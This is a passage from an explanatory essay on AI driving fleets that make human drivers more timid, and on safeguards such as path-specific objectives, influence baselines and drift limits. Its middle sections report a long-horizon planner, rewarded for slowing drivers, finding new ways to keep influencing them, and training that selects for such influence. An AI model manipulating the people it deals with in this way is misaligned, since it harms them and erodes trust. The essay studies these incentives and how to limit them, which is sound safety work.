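For a company that runs many cars, designers could instead limit how many encounters the software plans for. In the earlier fleet example, making a driver more timid brought a net benefit only from the seventh encounter, so software that considered only the current encounter would wait.

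The company would also have to choose its software updates carefully. If it kept whichever version had delayed its passengers least over several months, it could end up selecting versions that had made drivers timid, even though no version planned beyond one encounter. Population-based training had much the same effect in Krueger and colleagues' simulated feed.

A longer planning horizon does not necessarily make a car more considerate. Drivers who are tired of being cut off may stop giving way, but a car that predicts this can look for better ways to keep influencing them instead of cutting them off less. The long-term planner in the 2025 study by Sagheb and colleagues did this. The researchers had rewarded it for slowing drivers, and planning further ahead helped it do so.

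### Protecting drivers from a fleet

Safeguards against lasting change look most useful where a company could profit from drivers' habits or fears. Designers of that company's fleet could treat a driver's response in later encounters as delicate, but not their response in the current one. The car could still negotiate a merge, but its objective would not reward making the next one easier.

In the fleet example, the software would score future merges as if the probability of braking stayed at 0.90. The fleet would then lose 70 points, instead of 30, by merging seven times and 35 by waiting seven times, so it would wait.

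The software must still use an up-to-date estimate for the merge it is about to make. Suppose drivers have become bolder, and the probability that they brake has fallen from 0.97 to 0.90. A car still using 0.97 would calculate an expected penalty of 3 when the correct value is 10. One version of Farquhar and colleagues' method avoids this error by holding the delicate variable at its current value instead of its original one.

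With this safeguard, designers don't need to know why a driver has become timid. Habit, fear and expectations about the car can all go into one protected variable, much like the latent strategy in the planners discussed earlier. But some expectations are worth encouraging, such as the belief that a car will often stop for others. The car's influence in the left-turn experiment depended on that belief. A fleet that got no credit for earning this trust would have less reason to stop. Designers could protect drivers' fears and leave accurate expectations unprotected, but then they would have to tell the two apart.

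Drivers' habits and expectations are also probably not stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. Drivers in Sagheb and colleagues' first experiment became bolder even though the car planned for one encounter at a time and so had no incentive to change them. A fleet could likewise make drivers timid as a side effect. If a driver already brakes with probability 0.96, merging has an expected penalty of 4, so the fleet will merge even with the safeguard. Each merge could then make the driver more timid. The company would therefore also need to limit how often its cars force the same people to brake, or monitor how drivers change over time.

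### What would count as no influence

Most of these safeguards, including monitoring, require a baseline. Staying in the lane is a workable baseline for a single merge. It is less useful over months, because a car that stays in its lane still holds up the traffic behind it and may change what following distance other drivers consider normal. Literal inaction is no better, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second with no steering input will leave the road at the next bend.

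In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues used a random feed to represent no influence, but that feed has no equivalent on the road. Taking the fleet off the road wouldn't show what drivers would be like without its influence either, because many of its passengers would travel in other cars. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues argue that designers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

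Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the setting. For an educational system, they suggest a comparison with a human tutor. The equivalent on the road would be a competent human driver making the same journeys, which is already the standard of safety in the new United Nations rules. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline:

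Δ(t) = d(E[θ(t)] with the system, E[θ(t)] under the baseline)

One limit applies to Δ at each step and another to its sum over time. Suppose θ is a driver's probability of braking. If θ would be 0.98 after a year of traffic with the fleet and 0.91 after a year with human drivers, Δ is the difference, 0.07.

Kanwal and Tran describe the first limit as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap, so a sudden change could stay within the limit. The formula also compares averages, so a fleet that was equally likely to make a driver bolder or more timid could score zero. This would count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares the probabilities of all the possible changes.

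Kanwal and Tran have not tested their proposal, and the 2025 driving experiments measured how well a car could keep its influence without testing a safeguard to limit it. Researchers could adapt those experiments by splitting drivers into three groups. The first would meet the long-term planner as it is, the second would meet it with a path-specific objective, and the third would meet only human-driven cars. All three groups would then meet the same unfamiliar car, and differences in how readily they braked would show whether the safeguard had reduced the lasting effect.
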